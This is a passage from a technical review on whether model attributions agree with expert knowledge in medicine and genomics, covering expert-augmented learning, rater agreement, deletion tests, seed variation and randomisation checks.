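Those percentages do not measure agreement with clinicians, because Sonna and Grastien had no rules from experts and instead searched the training data for combinations that occurred only in positive cases. The breast cancer rule they found combines low concavity with low texture values in the cell nuclei, which is odd for a sign of cancer. The labels are almost certainly reversed, because the paper counts 357 cases as positive, and that is the number of benign tumours in this well-known dataset. The heart disease rule has a similar problem, since it includes having no major vessels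 visible under fluoroscopy, which in these data usually goes with a healthy heart. A cardiologist or a pathologist would probably have noticed both problems. The method is sound and offers a guarantee that rankings lack, but it needs rules from outside the data.

The structural Hamming distance compares two causal diagrams by counting the arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn one into the other. Suppose experts draw arrows from smoking to stained fingers and from smoking to lung cancer, while an algorithm draws them from smoking to lung cancer and from stained fingers to lung cancer. The algorithm has missed one arrow and added a wrong one, so the distance is 2. Every error counts the same, though reversing the arrow between smoking and cancer would be far more serious than missing the one to stained fingers. The score also requires two causal diagrams, but an ordinary predictive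 model does not contain one, and correlations alone often do not determine an arrow's direction.

### Expert-augmented machine learning

Asking doctors to rank 17 inputs gives a crude picture of what they know, because the effect of one input often depends on others. Asking them to assess thousands of patients would take too long. Expert-augmented machine learning is a compromise in which experts judge a limited number of subgroups that a model has picked out. It has four steps:

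1. The researchers train a large set of small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes a rule, such as "age over 75 and systolic blood pressure below 80", that defines a subgroup of patients. A lasso then keeps the rules that help most with prediction.
2. Clinicians see the typical values in each subgroup beside those of the whole population and rate the subgroup's risk on a five-point scale. They do not see the actual outcomes.
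3. The researchers rank the rules twice, by the outcome rate in the subgroup and by the clinicians' average rating, and subtract one rank from the other.
4. They divide the gap by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers, so that a gap counts for more when the clinicians agree among themselves.

For rule k the result is

scaled gap = (rank in the data − rank by the experts) / SD of the experts' answers

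The first rank comes from the outcomes of patients in the training data, although it is often called the model's rank. The method therefore compares experts' judgments with the data, in subgroups that were useful to the model. This avoids errors in attribution and makes the method good at finding faults in the data.

Gennatas and colleagues applied it to 24,508 intensive-care patients, with death in hospital as the outcome. The 15 clinicians took 41 minutes on average to rate all 126 rules. Their ratings were good overall. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by rating, actual mortality rose from each group to the next. The researchers then examined the rules with the largest gaps in rank, which reached 49 places.

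One of these rules described patients with the lowest coma scores but otherwise fairly good values, and the clinicians ranked it 43 places higher in risk than it ranked in the data. This gap exposed the miscoded variable, the coma score, which the database had set to its minimum for patients on ventilators. Among patients with a low score, 28% of those without a ventilator died, compared with 19% of those on one. The team that maintains the database confirmed the coding. Two rules that the clinicians ranked lower in risk than they ranked in the data led to the hidden confounder, ventilator status, which the model had inferred from the oxygen ratio.

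For four more rules, the clinicians underestimated the danger of high urea nitrogen or bilirubin in the blood, although published studies link both to death. If the researchers had taken the consensus from the literature instead of a survey, it would have matched the data on these rules.

### Does a large gap identify a bad rule?

If disagreement with experts is a sign of artefacts, removing the most disputed rules should help a model on new data, where the artefacts may have changed. Gennatas and colleagues tested this on a later version of the database, which contained the same patients with some variables recoded, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. Removing disputed rules reduced performance on data like the training set but improved it on both later sets. It also halved the number of training patients the model needed to reach its best performance, from about 800 to 400. But performance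 fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most, so some of the disputed rules were evidently useful.

Digitale and colleagues repeated the exercise in children's intensive care to study when a child can come off a ventilator. Their data covered 1,436 periods on a ventilator, divided into 56,378 four-hour windows. A window counted as a success if, 12 hours later, the child had come off the ventilator and then stayed off for 48 hours. The 25 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, rated 46 rules. Their average ratings explained 66% of the variation in success rates between the subgroups (R² = 0.66).

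Removing the three rules with the largest scaled gaps changed the AUC as follows:

| Patients | All 46 rules | Three rules removed |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients from the training hospital | 0.817 | 0.814 |
| Patients from the second hospital | 0.791 | 0.799 |

As in the earlier study, performance fell slightly at the hospital where the model was trained and rose at the other. Only the gain was statistically significant, and Digitale and colleagues consider it too small to matter clinically. The two hospitals also belong to the same academic centre and use the same records system. The researchers had no separate data for choosing how many rules to remove, so they reported several versions, of which the one with three rules removed performed best.

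*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system of this kind, which is larger than the earlier ones. It started with 3,198 rules extracted from a model trained on second-by-second vital signs in a Chinese hospital. A lasso cut them to 389, and clinician review and then retraining left 180. The F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events the system catches, rose from 0.48 to 0.52 and then to 0.56 on test patients from the same hospital. On American patients, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the best-tuned version of the original model. That comparison covers the lasso, the review and the retraining together, so it does not show how much the clinicians contributed.

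Dividing the gap by the spread of the answers can rank a rule with a small gap above one with a larger gap. In the study by Digitale and colleagues, a rule with a gap of only 9 places ranked among the five most discrepant because the clinicians' answers had a standard deviation of just 0.29, while a rule with a gap of 22 places and a standard deviation of 1.06 ranked lower. This is sensible if similar answers reflect shared knowledge. But clinicians can also agree because they all choose "no difference" for a subgroup that means little to them, and their agreement then counts as strong evidence against the rule. This happened with the third most discrepant rule, which the researchers removed.

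### A closer look at rule 45

The largest disagreement in the children's study was over rule 45, the survey item about children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. These children were also slightly less sedated than average, and staff had not recently ruled them out for a trial of breathing on their own. The rule ranked 1 in the data, meaning the lowest chance of success, but clinicians ranked it 43 of 46. With a standard deviation of about 0.65, the scaled gap is −42/0.65, or roughly −65. The next largest scaled gap was 38. The success rate for children who fit the rule was 0 in the training data, 0.2 in the test set and 0.4 at the second hospital.

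Digitale and colleagues attribute the varying rates to different populations and the clinicians' high rating to the 12-hour figure. A clinician might have imagined a child whom doctors already considered ready to come off the ventilator after 12 hours, and who would therefore have healthy lungs, but the figure meant only that the child was still on the ventilator at that point. The two explanations do not fit together well. If the clinicians were too optimistic, the success rate should have been low everywhere, yet rates of 0.2 and 0.4 are very high for this study. The average success rate across all windows is only about 2%, because each period on the ventilator produces about one successful window at most.

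Chance is another possible explanation. The article reports the rates but not the number of windows behind each one, and a rate of zero is weaker evidence when that number is small. If the true rate were 20%, ten windows would all fail 11% of the time, and 20 windows would all fail 1% of the time. If the true rate were the average of 2%, even 100 windows would all fail about 14% of the time. The other two rates, 0.2 and 0.4, could also come from very small groups, such as one success in five and two in five. Rule 45 also drew attention because it was the most extreme of 46, and extreme results are more likely than others to be partly due to luck.

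The study's design may explain the zero better than either. The researchers excluded children who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator. Rule 45 concerns the window that ends at 12 hours, and the outcome is the child's status 12 hours later, at the 24-hour mark. The data therefore left out any child who had come off successfully before then. Only a removal right around the 24-hour mark could count as a success, so the rate had to be close to zero however healthy the children were. If this explanation is right, the zero is a data artefact caused by selection, and the clinicians may have been right about the children they see in practice, many of whom come off quickly.

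The exclusion also applied to the other two groups of patients, so it cannot explain why their rates were higher, but a few borderline removals in tiny subgroups could. The counts for each group and the exact times of removal would show whether they did. Without that information, rule 45 is equally weak evidence of a mistake by the clinicians and of a difference between hospitals.

### How reliable are the experts?

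Experts often disagree with one another, and the usual measure of this is kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two doctors agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4. Cohen's κ is for two raters, and Fleiss's κ is for more than two.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, cite κ values of 0.34 for agreement among pathologists diagnosing certain breast lesions, 0.28 among psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and under 0.1 among annotators looking for pneumonia in X-ray reports. In their own study, 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable) using six familiar measurements. The researchers trained a separate model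 on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on patients from another hospital's database. The average κ between pairs of models was 0.26, and the models differed in which of the six measurements they relied on most. An attribution could therefore match one consultant's priorities but contradict another's.

Combining the grades of all 11 consultants by majority vote consistently gave models that were worse than the best available. Sylolypavan and colleagues got better results in most cases by first leaving out consultants whose grades a model could not reproduce from the six measurements. They also found no single consultant whose judgement deserved to override the rest. Their selection method could exclude a consultant who notices subtle combinations of measurements, because a simple model may be unable to reproduce that consultant's grades.

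κ can be low even when experts are not guessing. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of explanations for 50 patient episodes. Fleiss's κ was 0.04 for the quality of the medical concepts, 0.18 for usefulness in practice and −0.06 for faithfulness. The paper attributes the low values to small differences between the explanations and to the specialists' different thresholds for declaring a tie. κ's correction for chance may also have lowered them. If two raters each independently prefer the same explanation 90% of the time, they agree in 82% of cases, but κ is 0 because that much agreement is expected by chance. The low agreement on faithfulness is the least surprising result, since nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it.

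Experts can be a poor standard even when they agree with each other. In *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, Pičulin, Smole and colleagues (2022) built models to predict how six measures of heart disease would change over ten years. They turned the models' Shapley values into statements and asked 13 experts whether each was true. For four of the six measures, average agreement was between 47% and 52%, about what random answers would give. The same experts also forecast the measures for ten patients, and the models had a smaller average error on five of the six.

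Pičulin and colleagues give three possible reasons for the disagreement: the explanations were wrong, they described relationships that nobody had documented, or the experts found the questions too unfamiliar to judge. The wording of the statements may be a fourth reason, because they said that a patient's current value would "cause" a change, whereas Shapley values describe how the model uses an input. An expert could correctly reject the causal claim even if the attribution was faithful and the model accurate, and the mismatch would then be a comparison error.

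*T-FIX* (2025) tested whether agreement with experts indicates accuracy by scoring how well six language models' explanations matched criteria that experts use. Across its datasets, it found no consistent link between that score and the accuracy of the models' answers.

A written consensus also has gaps, and the scores usually count a gap against the model. The claim support rate in *XAI-Refine* treats a brain connection that nobody has studied the same as one that a model picked up from noise. It also relies on a fixed snapshot of the literature, so it misses any support published later. A real new finding therefore lowers the score because it is not yet in the consensus, although literature mining can sometimes find markers before specialists recognise them. Expert surveys have a similar weakness. Digitale and colleagues point out that their method gives experts the most weight when they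 agree with one another, even though a shared bias will also make them agree.

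## Could the mismatch be an error of the explanation, or peculiar to one model?

The agreement scores described above are calculated on the assumption that the attributions describe the model correctly, so researchers should check this first when a score is low. If the attributions are wrong, the mismatch is a comparison error and experts have nothing to explain. Researchers should also retrain the model to see whether the pattern recurs, because a pattern that equally accurate models lack may reflect one training run more than it reflects patients or genes.

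### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test checks whether the inputs with the highest attributions really drive a prediction:

1. Rank the inputs by their attributions for one prediction.
2. Replace the top input with a neutral value, such as the population average or a grey pixel, and record the model's new output.
3. Replace the next input as well, and continue until every input is neutral.
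4. Plot the output against the share of inputs replaced, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Repeat the test with the inputs in random order.

If the attribution is faithful, the output falls quickly and the area is small. An insertion test starts with every input neutral and restores them in order of attribution, so a faithful attribution gives a large area. Here is an invented model with four inputs:

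| Test and order | Start | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, by attribution | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Deletion, random | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, by attribution | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, random | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The area means little unless it is compared with the area for a random order, because it also depends on the model and the neutral value. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), the difference from random across 30 sales series averaged 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, and both remained significant when the researchers changed the attribution method's random seed. The two tests can favour different methods. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence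 Fusion* (2026), a study of image models, insertion tended to favour methods that highlight broad regions.

Both tests feed the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. A half-grey X-ray may lower the output because it looks strange, even if the grey half contained nothing important. Conversely, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that entirely black images can produce confident predictions. One remedy, known as ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked inputs from every example in the dataset, trains a new model and compares its loss of accuracy with the loss after random deletions. Even then, the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer, as *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes. For example, a lung-shaped hole still shows where the lung was.

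Retraining also tests whether the remaining inputs contain enough information for a new model, which may differ from what the original model used. The difference is large in genomics, where many genes carry the same information. In *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023) examined models that identify 33 types of cancer from the activity of 16,335 genes. For a simple linear classifier, the 50 or so top-ranked genes were enough to preserve a typical prediction, but the researchers had to remove roughly 800 top-ranked genes to spoil it. Almost any 800 genes chosen at random also gave good accuracy.

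A well-known cancer gene can therefore be missing from the top of the list because the model relied on other genes that carry the same information. Bontonou and colleagues also simulated data in which they knew which groups of genes distinguished each cancer. In the more realistic simulation, only 43% of the linear classifier's top genes belonged to the right groups. The figure rose to 96% after the researchers spread each gene's score over the genes correlated with it. For data like these, it makes more sense to compare expert knowledge with groups of genes than with single genes.

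### An audit of explanations in genomics

Few genomics papers include such tests. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the details, and a manual check of 100 papers agreed with the extraction 98% of the time. Of the papers surveyed, 86% used only one interpretation method, nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the explanations made sense, and 2.81% included laboratory experiments. Most showed one to three successful examples.

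The survey found few reported failures, perhaps partly because its coding rules did not count an unexpected result as a failure if the paper presented it as a possible new finding. Some faulty explanations may therefore have entered the literature as possible discoveries.

Zhou and colleagues then ran a benchmark on transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and help to switch genes on or off. They trained three existing DNA models to predict whether a factor binds to a given sequence, using about 289,000 training sequences for five factors. They explained the predictions with five methods:

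- In silico mutagenesis changes one DNA letter at a time and records the effect on the prediction.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many randomly altered copies of the sequence.
- DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both divide up the difference between the prediction and the prediction for a neutral baseline.
- The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position alters what the model predicts at other positions.

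The average rank correlation between two methods ranged from −0.021 to 0.373. But these correlations cover every position in the sequence, and most positions matter so little that their order is largely noise. The methods agreed better on the top 20 positions. The closest pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, had a Jaccard similarity (another name for IoU) of 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 positions, although Zhou and colleagues take it to mean that the methods agree on fewer than half.

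They also compared the explanations with known binding sites. For each sequence, they took the stretch with the highest total attribution and measured what fraction of the site it covered. The accuracy and overlap below are for the most accurate of the three models. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and includes both bound and unbound sequences.

| Factor | Reason for including it | Accuracy | Typical overlap | Sequences with an annotated site |
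|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95% | Above 0.5 | 41% |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | 89% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 26% |
| GATA1 | Short motif of about six letters | 94% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 35% |
| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in G and C | 87% | Near 0 | 11% |
| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in A and T | 85% | Near 0 | 5% |

SP1 and TBP are hard because a model can often recognise their bound sequences without finding the binding site, just by learning that they contain more G and C, or more A and T, than unbound ones. Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length, but they don't mention matching letter proportions, which would have made this shortcut less useful.

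The scarcity of annotated sites in the TBP data supports the same conclusion. If half the sequences are unbound, only about a tenth of the TBP-bound ones have an annotated site, compared with about four-fifths for CTCF. A model trained on the TBP data would have to learn something besides the annotated site to reach 85% accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues see the near-zero overlap as a failure of the explanations, confounded by background composition. But if the models relied on composition, an attribution that missed the binding site may have been faithful, and the mismatch would show that the models had learned a shortcut. The deletion tests don't show which reading is right. For SP1 and TBP, masking the top-ranked positions hardly lowered the predicted probability, whichever method chose them. That could mean that all five methods picked the wrong positions, or that the signal was spread across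 too many positions for any short list to capture. Retraining the models with unbound sequences similar in composition to the bound ones would help to decide between these possibilities.

### When should two methods disagree?

Some disagreement between explanation methods is expected because they calculate different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example with one input x and the output 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has levelled off, so a method based on the local slope treats the input as almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes from the baseline to x = 1 and attributes the full 0.993 to the input. Both numbers are correct, because a small change in x at x = 1 would hardly affect the output, while resetting x to 0 would remove all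 of it.

Interventional and conditional Shapley values differ for a similar reason, as the example of smoking and stained fingers showed. The baseline matters as well. According to Sarpong and Commey, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and with an average baseline can disagree about the sign of most inputs. They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, such as pixels or regions.
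2. Compare how the methods treat missing inputs, and which baselines they use.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

The genomics benchmark fails the first step of this protocol. The categorical Jacobian measures how positions in the sequence depend on one another, whereas the other methods explain the binding prediction, so the Jacobian's near-zero correlation with integrated gradients is not surprising. The methods that agree most closely work in similar ways. In silico mutagenesis and LIME, which both alter the sequence and measure how the prediction changes, have the highest rank correlation, and the two baseline methods have the most similar top-20 lists.

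Sarpong and Commey go further and say that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. That seems too strong. In their example, the gap between 0.034 and 0.993 doesn't show that either method is wrong, but it does show that the model's response has levelled off, which is a fact about the model.

Explanation methods can also introduce bias. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined language models trained with ten random seeds, looking for attributions that favour certain words or positions. Different methods showed different biases on the same trained model, so at least some of the bias came from the methods. If a method's bias happens to match what experts expect, it will look like agreement between the model and the experts.

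### Does the attribution mean what the expert reads into it?

An attribution can be faithful and still mislead the person reading it. *Semantic Match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes low-level features, which are single entries in the data, from high-level features, which are patterns across many entries. If systolic blood pressure gets a high score, a doctor knows what the score refers to, but a single pixel has no such meaning. When a heat map highlights part of a scan, the doctor supplies the meaning by recognising a shape, and the model may be responding to something else in the same place. In one example from the paper, a classifier's heat map looked convincing for the sensible class, but its heat map for a very different class was nearly the same.

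An attribution has semantic match when it means what the reader takes it to mean. Suppose a doctor sees a heat map over the liver and concludes that the model detects fatty liver. The doctor can test this reading by checking whether all scans with a similar heat map show fatty liver, and whether all scans with fatty liver produce a similar heat map. If healthy livers also produce a similar heat map, the model may only be locating the liver.

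Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, turned the idea into a measurement. The researcher writes down a hypothesis with a condition and an expected result, for example: if a street scene contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing. The validity of the hypothesis is

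validity = P(the attribution behaves as expected | the condition holds)

If 150 of 200 such scenes pass the 80% threshold, the validity is 0.75. The threshold counts 79% and 5% equally as failures, so the researchers also measure how far the explanations typically are from one that fits the hypothesis. They then test whether that distance can separate the cases that fit from those that don't. The procedure guards against picking convincing examples after the fact, but someone must first label the pedestrians, crossings or fatty livers.

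### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a faithful, correctly understood attribution describes only one model. Many models can predict about equally well while using the inputs differently, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. To measure how much this changes the explanations, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets and compared their Shapley values for cases in which all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation between the Shapley values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons.

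Pairs of tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree model and the linear one. For criminal defendants whom both models rated as high-risk, for example, the tree model XGBoost gave most weight to prior convictions, while the linear model gave most weight to age. The models differ partly because tree models can learn interactions. If experience raises income only for educated people, a tree model can represent that, but an ordinary linear model has to give experience the same effect for everybody.

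The size of the gap is less certain. Two models counted as agreeing if they predicted the same class, even if one gave it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. The linear model was also less accurate, at 79% against about 82% for the trees. More importantly, the study computed Shapley values with one algorithm for the trees and another for the linear model, and the two may treat missing inputs differently. When it applied LIME to all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, but some of the drop could come from using the same method for every model.

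The study also claims to rule out chance variation in training, because XGBoost models trained with different seeds gave identical explanations. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so these were probably copies of the same model. Neural networks, which do start from random weights, had an average correlation of only 0.552 with one another, barely higher than with tree or linear models.

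Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues separated the sources of this variation in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). They trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the data, or only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) within each pool. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top-ranked inputs the most, while on images the three sources differed less.

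Correlated inputs make the problem worse. If two genes are almost always active together, the model from one training run may rely on the first gene and the model from the next run on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) recommends averaging the attributions over independently trained models, which gives the two genes similar scores. The average suits a researcher studying the biology, but it may not describe any single model, so a hospital that wants to know what its own model does still needs the attribution for that model.

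Some uses tolerate more variation than others. In a gene activity experiment in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, a typical gene's percentile rank under integrated gradients had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across seeds, compared with 28 for random rankings. The overall ranking is therefore fairly reproducible, but a shift of 10 points could move a gene from the top 5% to the top 15% and off a shortlist. Rankings of larger units may vary less. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compared image models by how they ranked regions rather than pixels, and most of its correlations remained stable across seeds.

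Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for single cases. It is the average rank correlation between the explanations of every pair of models that make the same prediction. When four models scored above 0.7, their explanations agreed with that of a fifth model 89% of the time, compared with 34% when they scored below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well elsewhere.

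### Stable explanations can still be biased

Some neural networks have hidden units that represent known genes and pathways, connected according to biological databases. Researchers can read a pathway's importance directly from its unit. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) tested how much these readings depend on the random seed and on the wiring. Among 25 published models of this kind, it found only one that its developers had trained repeatedly.

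P-NET, which predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread, was retrained 50 times with different starting weights. Accuracy was similar each time, and so were many importance scores, but some changed markedly. In two layers, the unit ranked most important in the published network ranked only second in the retrained copies. DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable, with correlations between copies ranging from −0.98 to 0.98.

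Retraining cannot expose a bias that every copy shares. Units with many paths through them receive more information, so they tend to score higher whatever the data contain. To show this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny first gave P-NET artificial data in which every gene predicted the outcome perfectly, so all genes should have scored the same. The scores still differed, consistently across copies. They then shuffled the patients' outcomes so that the network had nothing real to learn. The scores were again reproducible, and their correlation with the scores from the real data was 0.48.

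As a correction, they subtracted the shuffled-outcome scores from the real ones. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is central to prostate cancer, kept a high score, while TP53, a much-studied cancer gene with many connections, fell below zero. The literature they cite in support only shows that the corrected scores are plausible. The subtraction might also hide well-connected genes that do matter.

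They also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The original scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers, and the corrected scores had correlations of −0.02 to 0.47. This suggests that much of the original similarity came from the wiring, although subtracting one set of noisy scores from another would also lower the correlations.

### Before asking an expert

These results suggest an order of work for researchers who find a mismatch:

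1. State which output the attribution explains, the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs. If experts will interpret a high-level pattern, write the expected pattern as a testable hypothesis before looking at examples.
2. Apply several attribution methods. Zhou and colleagues recommend at least three of different kinds. Work through the four-step protocol where they disagree, and compare each method with a random order in deletion and insertion tests.
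3. Retrain the model with many seeds, and on resampled patients too, since a new seed alone does not change the data. Report how much each attribution varies, and group inputs that are strongly correlated.
4. Repeat the analysis with another class of model of similar accuracy, using the same attribution method and baseline. If a pattern disappears in a linear model, check whether it is an interaction that such a model cannot represent.
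5. If the network has built-in biological structure, train copies on shuffled outcomes to see which scores come from the wiring.

Asking an expert to interpret the pattern is worthwhile only after these steps, and the expert should see the variation as well as the average. Because all the models learn from the same records, a pattern can pass every step and still be an artefact, as the asthma pattern probably was.

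## Does a match with known science show that the model has learned it?

When textbook cancer genes come out at the top of a model's attributions, researchers tend to conclude that the model has learned some biology. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the same genes would come out on top if the model had learned nothing. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | learned) / P(match | not learned)

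Suppose a researcher starts by assuming a 50% chance that a model has learned the biology, and a model that has learned it would recover the known markers 95% of the time. A match raises that chance to only 54% if an untrained network would recover the markers 80% of the time, but to 95% if an untrained network would recover them 5% of the time. To estimate how often a match would occur without learning, researchers need to run the same analysis on controls that cannot have learned the biology.

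### Random genes that predict survival

An early warning came from cancer research that used simple statistics, not neural networks. Many studies had argued that a biological process matters in breast cancer because its signature, a set of genes whose activity marks the process, predicted how long patients lived. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested three signatures unrelated to cancer. These marked the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the place on the body that skin cells came from, and the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice. All three predicted survival in 295 patients.

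They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Of the 47, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes predicted survival significantly.

The common cause was cell division. Tumours that grow fast are more dangerous, and 58% of the genes measured were correlated with an index of how many cells were dividing. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for this index, the published and random signatures lost almost all their power to predict survival. Shuffling the index among patients before the adjustment left the predictions intact, so the adjustment had not simply damaged the data. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not solve the problem, because so many other genes are also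 correlated with cell division.

The original studies tested whether a signature predicts survival at all, but they should have tested whether it predicts survival better than other genes do. A model's top genes should also be compared with other genes.

### A classifier of 33 tumour types

Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, ran several such controls on one neural network, which uses the activity of 60,660 gene features to identify which of 33 tumour types a sample comes from. The network classified 93.1% of test samples correctly. Grundy scored the genes with gradient × input, which multiplies each gene's activity by the slope of the output with respect to that gene.

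The top genes included KLK3 (which codes for PSA, the protein used in prostate screening), ALB (albumin, made in the liver), TG (thyroglobulin, made in the thyroid) and SFTPB (a protein that keeps the lungs' air sacs open). An enrichment test against a public collection of signatures found 54 significant associations, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar activity. Many papers would have reported, without further tests, that the model had learned known biology.

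Grundy also ranked the genes by the attributions of untrained networks and by average activity, which requires no network. Both rankings beat the random genes too, and the signatures they matched were specific to the tumour type and fitted the right tissue. The enrichment result therefore can't show that the network learned anything from training.

The network's reliance on the genes was easier to test directly. Grundy replaced the values of the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how far the classification margin fell. The margin is the correct type's score minus the highest score among the other types, measured in logits. A fall of one logit divides the odds of the correct type over that other type by about 2.7.

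| How the genes were ranked | More associations than matched random genes? | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, gradient × input | Yes | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | Yes | 19.9 |
| Average activity | Yes | 17.1 |
| Trained network, slope alone | No associations | Under 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | (baseline) | Under 1 |

Integrated gradients on the trained network did about as well as gradient × input, with a fall of 29.3. The trained rankings did clearly better than ranking by average activity, but the latter still achieved 60% of the fall. This is probably because the genes most active in an organ also help identify it, and the trained network uses them. The size of the change made by replacing a very active gene cannot alone explain the result, since replacing random genes of similar activity had almost no effect. The untrained network's "explanation"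 was therefore partly right about the trained network, but only by coincidence.

The slope alone gave no associations, although it came from the same trained network. A gene can have a steep slope but be barely expressed in a given tumour, so replacing its value changes the prediction little. A researcher who had used only this method might have made a comparison error by reporting that the network does not use known biology.

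Two further results limit what we can conclude from the match. The sets of marker genes had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.20 between different configurations of the model and 0.23 between runs with different random starting weights. At 0.23, two lists of equal length share about 37% of their genes, so quite different lists can all look right to a biologist. Grundy also found that the matched signatures mostly reflect tissue identity rather than cancer-specific processes. A healthy prostate also makes PSA, so KLK3 helps the network recognise a prostate but does not show that it has learned anything about how prostate cancer develops.

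### Why untrained networks find real markers

An untrained network has random slopes, but the gene activities it receives are real. Suppose albumin has an activity of 14 in a liver tumour and three other genes have activities of 3, 2 and 1. If the random slopes are 0.3, −0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, gradient × input gives 4.2, −1.5, 1.2 and 0.4. Albumin ranks first even though its slope is the smallest. Another set of random weights might give albumin a negative slope and put it last, but each time roughly half of the liver's most active genes will have positive slopes, and those genes will fill the top of the list.

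In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found the same effect in images and proposed two tests, on which today's randomisation tests are based. The first compares a trained network's attributions with those of a copy that has random weights. The second compares them with those of a copy trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training examples. If the attributions barely change, they can't reflect what the network learned.

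Plain gradients changed a great deal in these tests, gradient × input changed less, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, hardly changed. A bird in a photograph stayed recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions became random almost at once, which was not visible in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, produces pictures much like some of these heat maps.

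*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against stated alternatives.

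However, a sound method can fail a randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a reasonable heat map will cover that object whether or not the network is trained. The paper built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, giving clearly different maps for trained and random networks. Gene activity data resemble the photograph with one object, since the most conspicuous genes are often the informative ones. If the genes highlighted for trained and untrained networks overlap, the comparison is therefore inconclusive, and the researcher needs a test like Grundy's replacement of genes.

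### Does the biological wiring matter?

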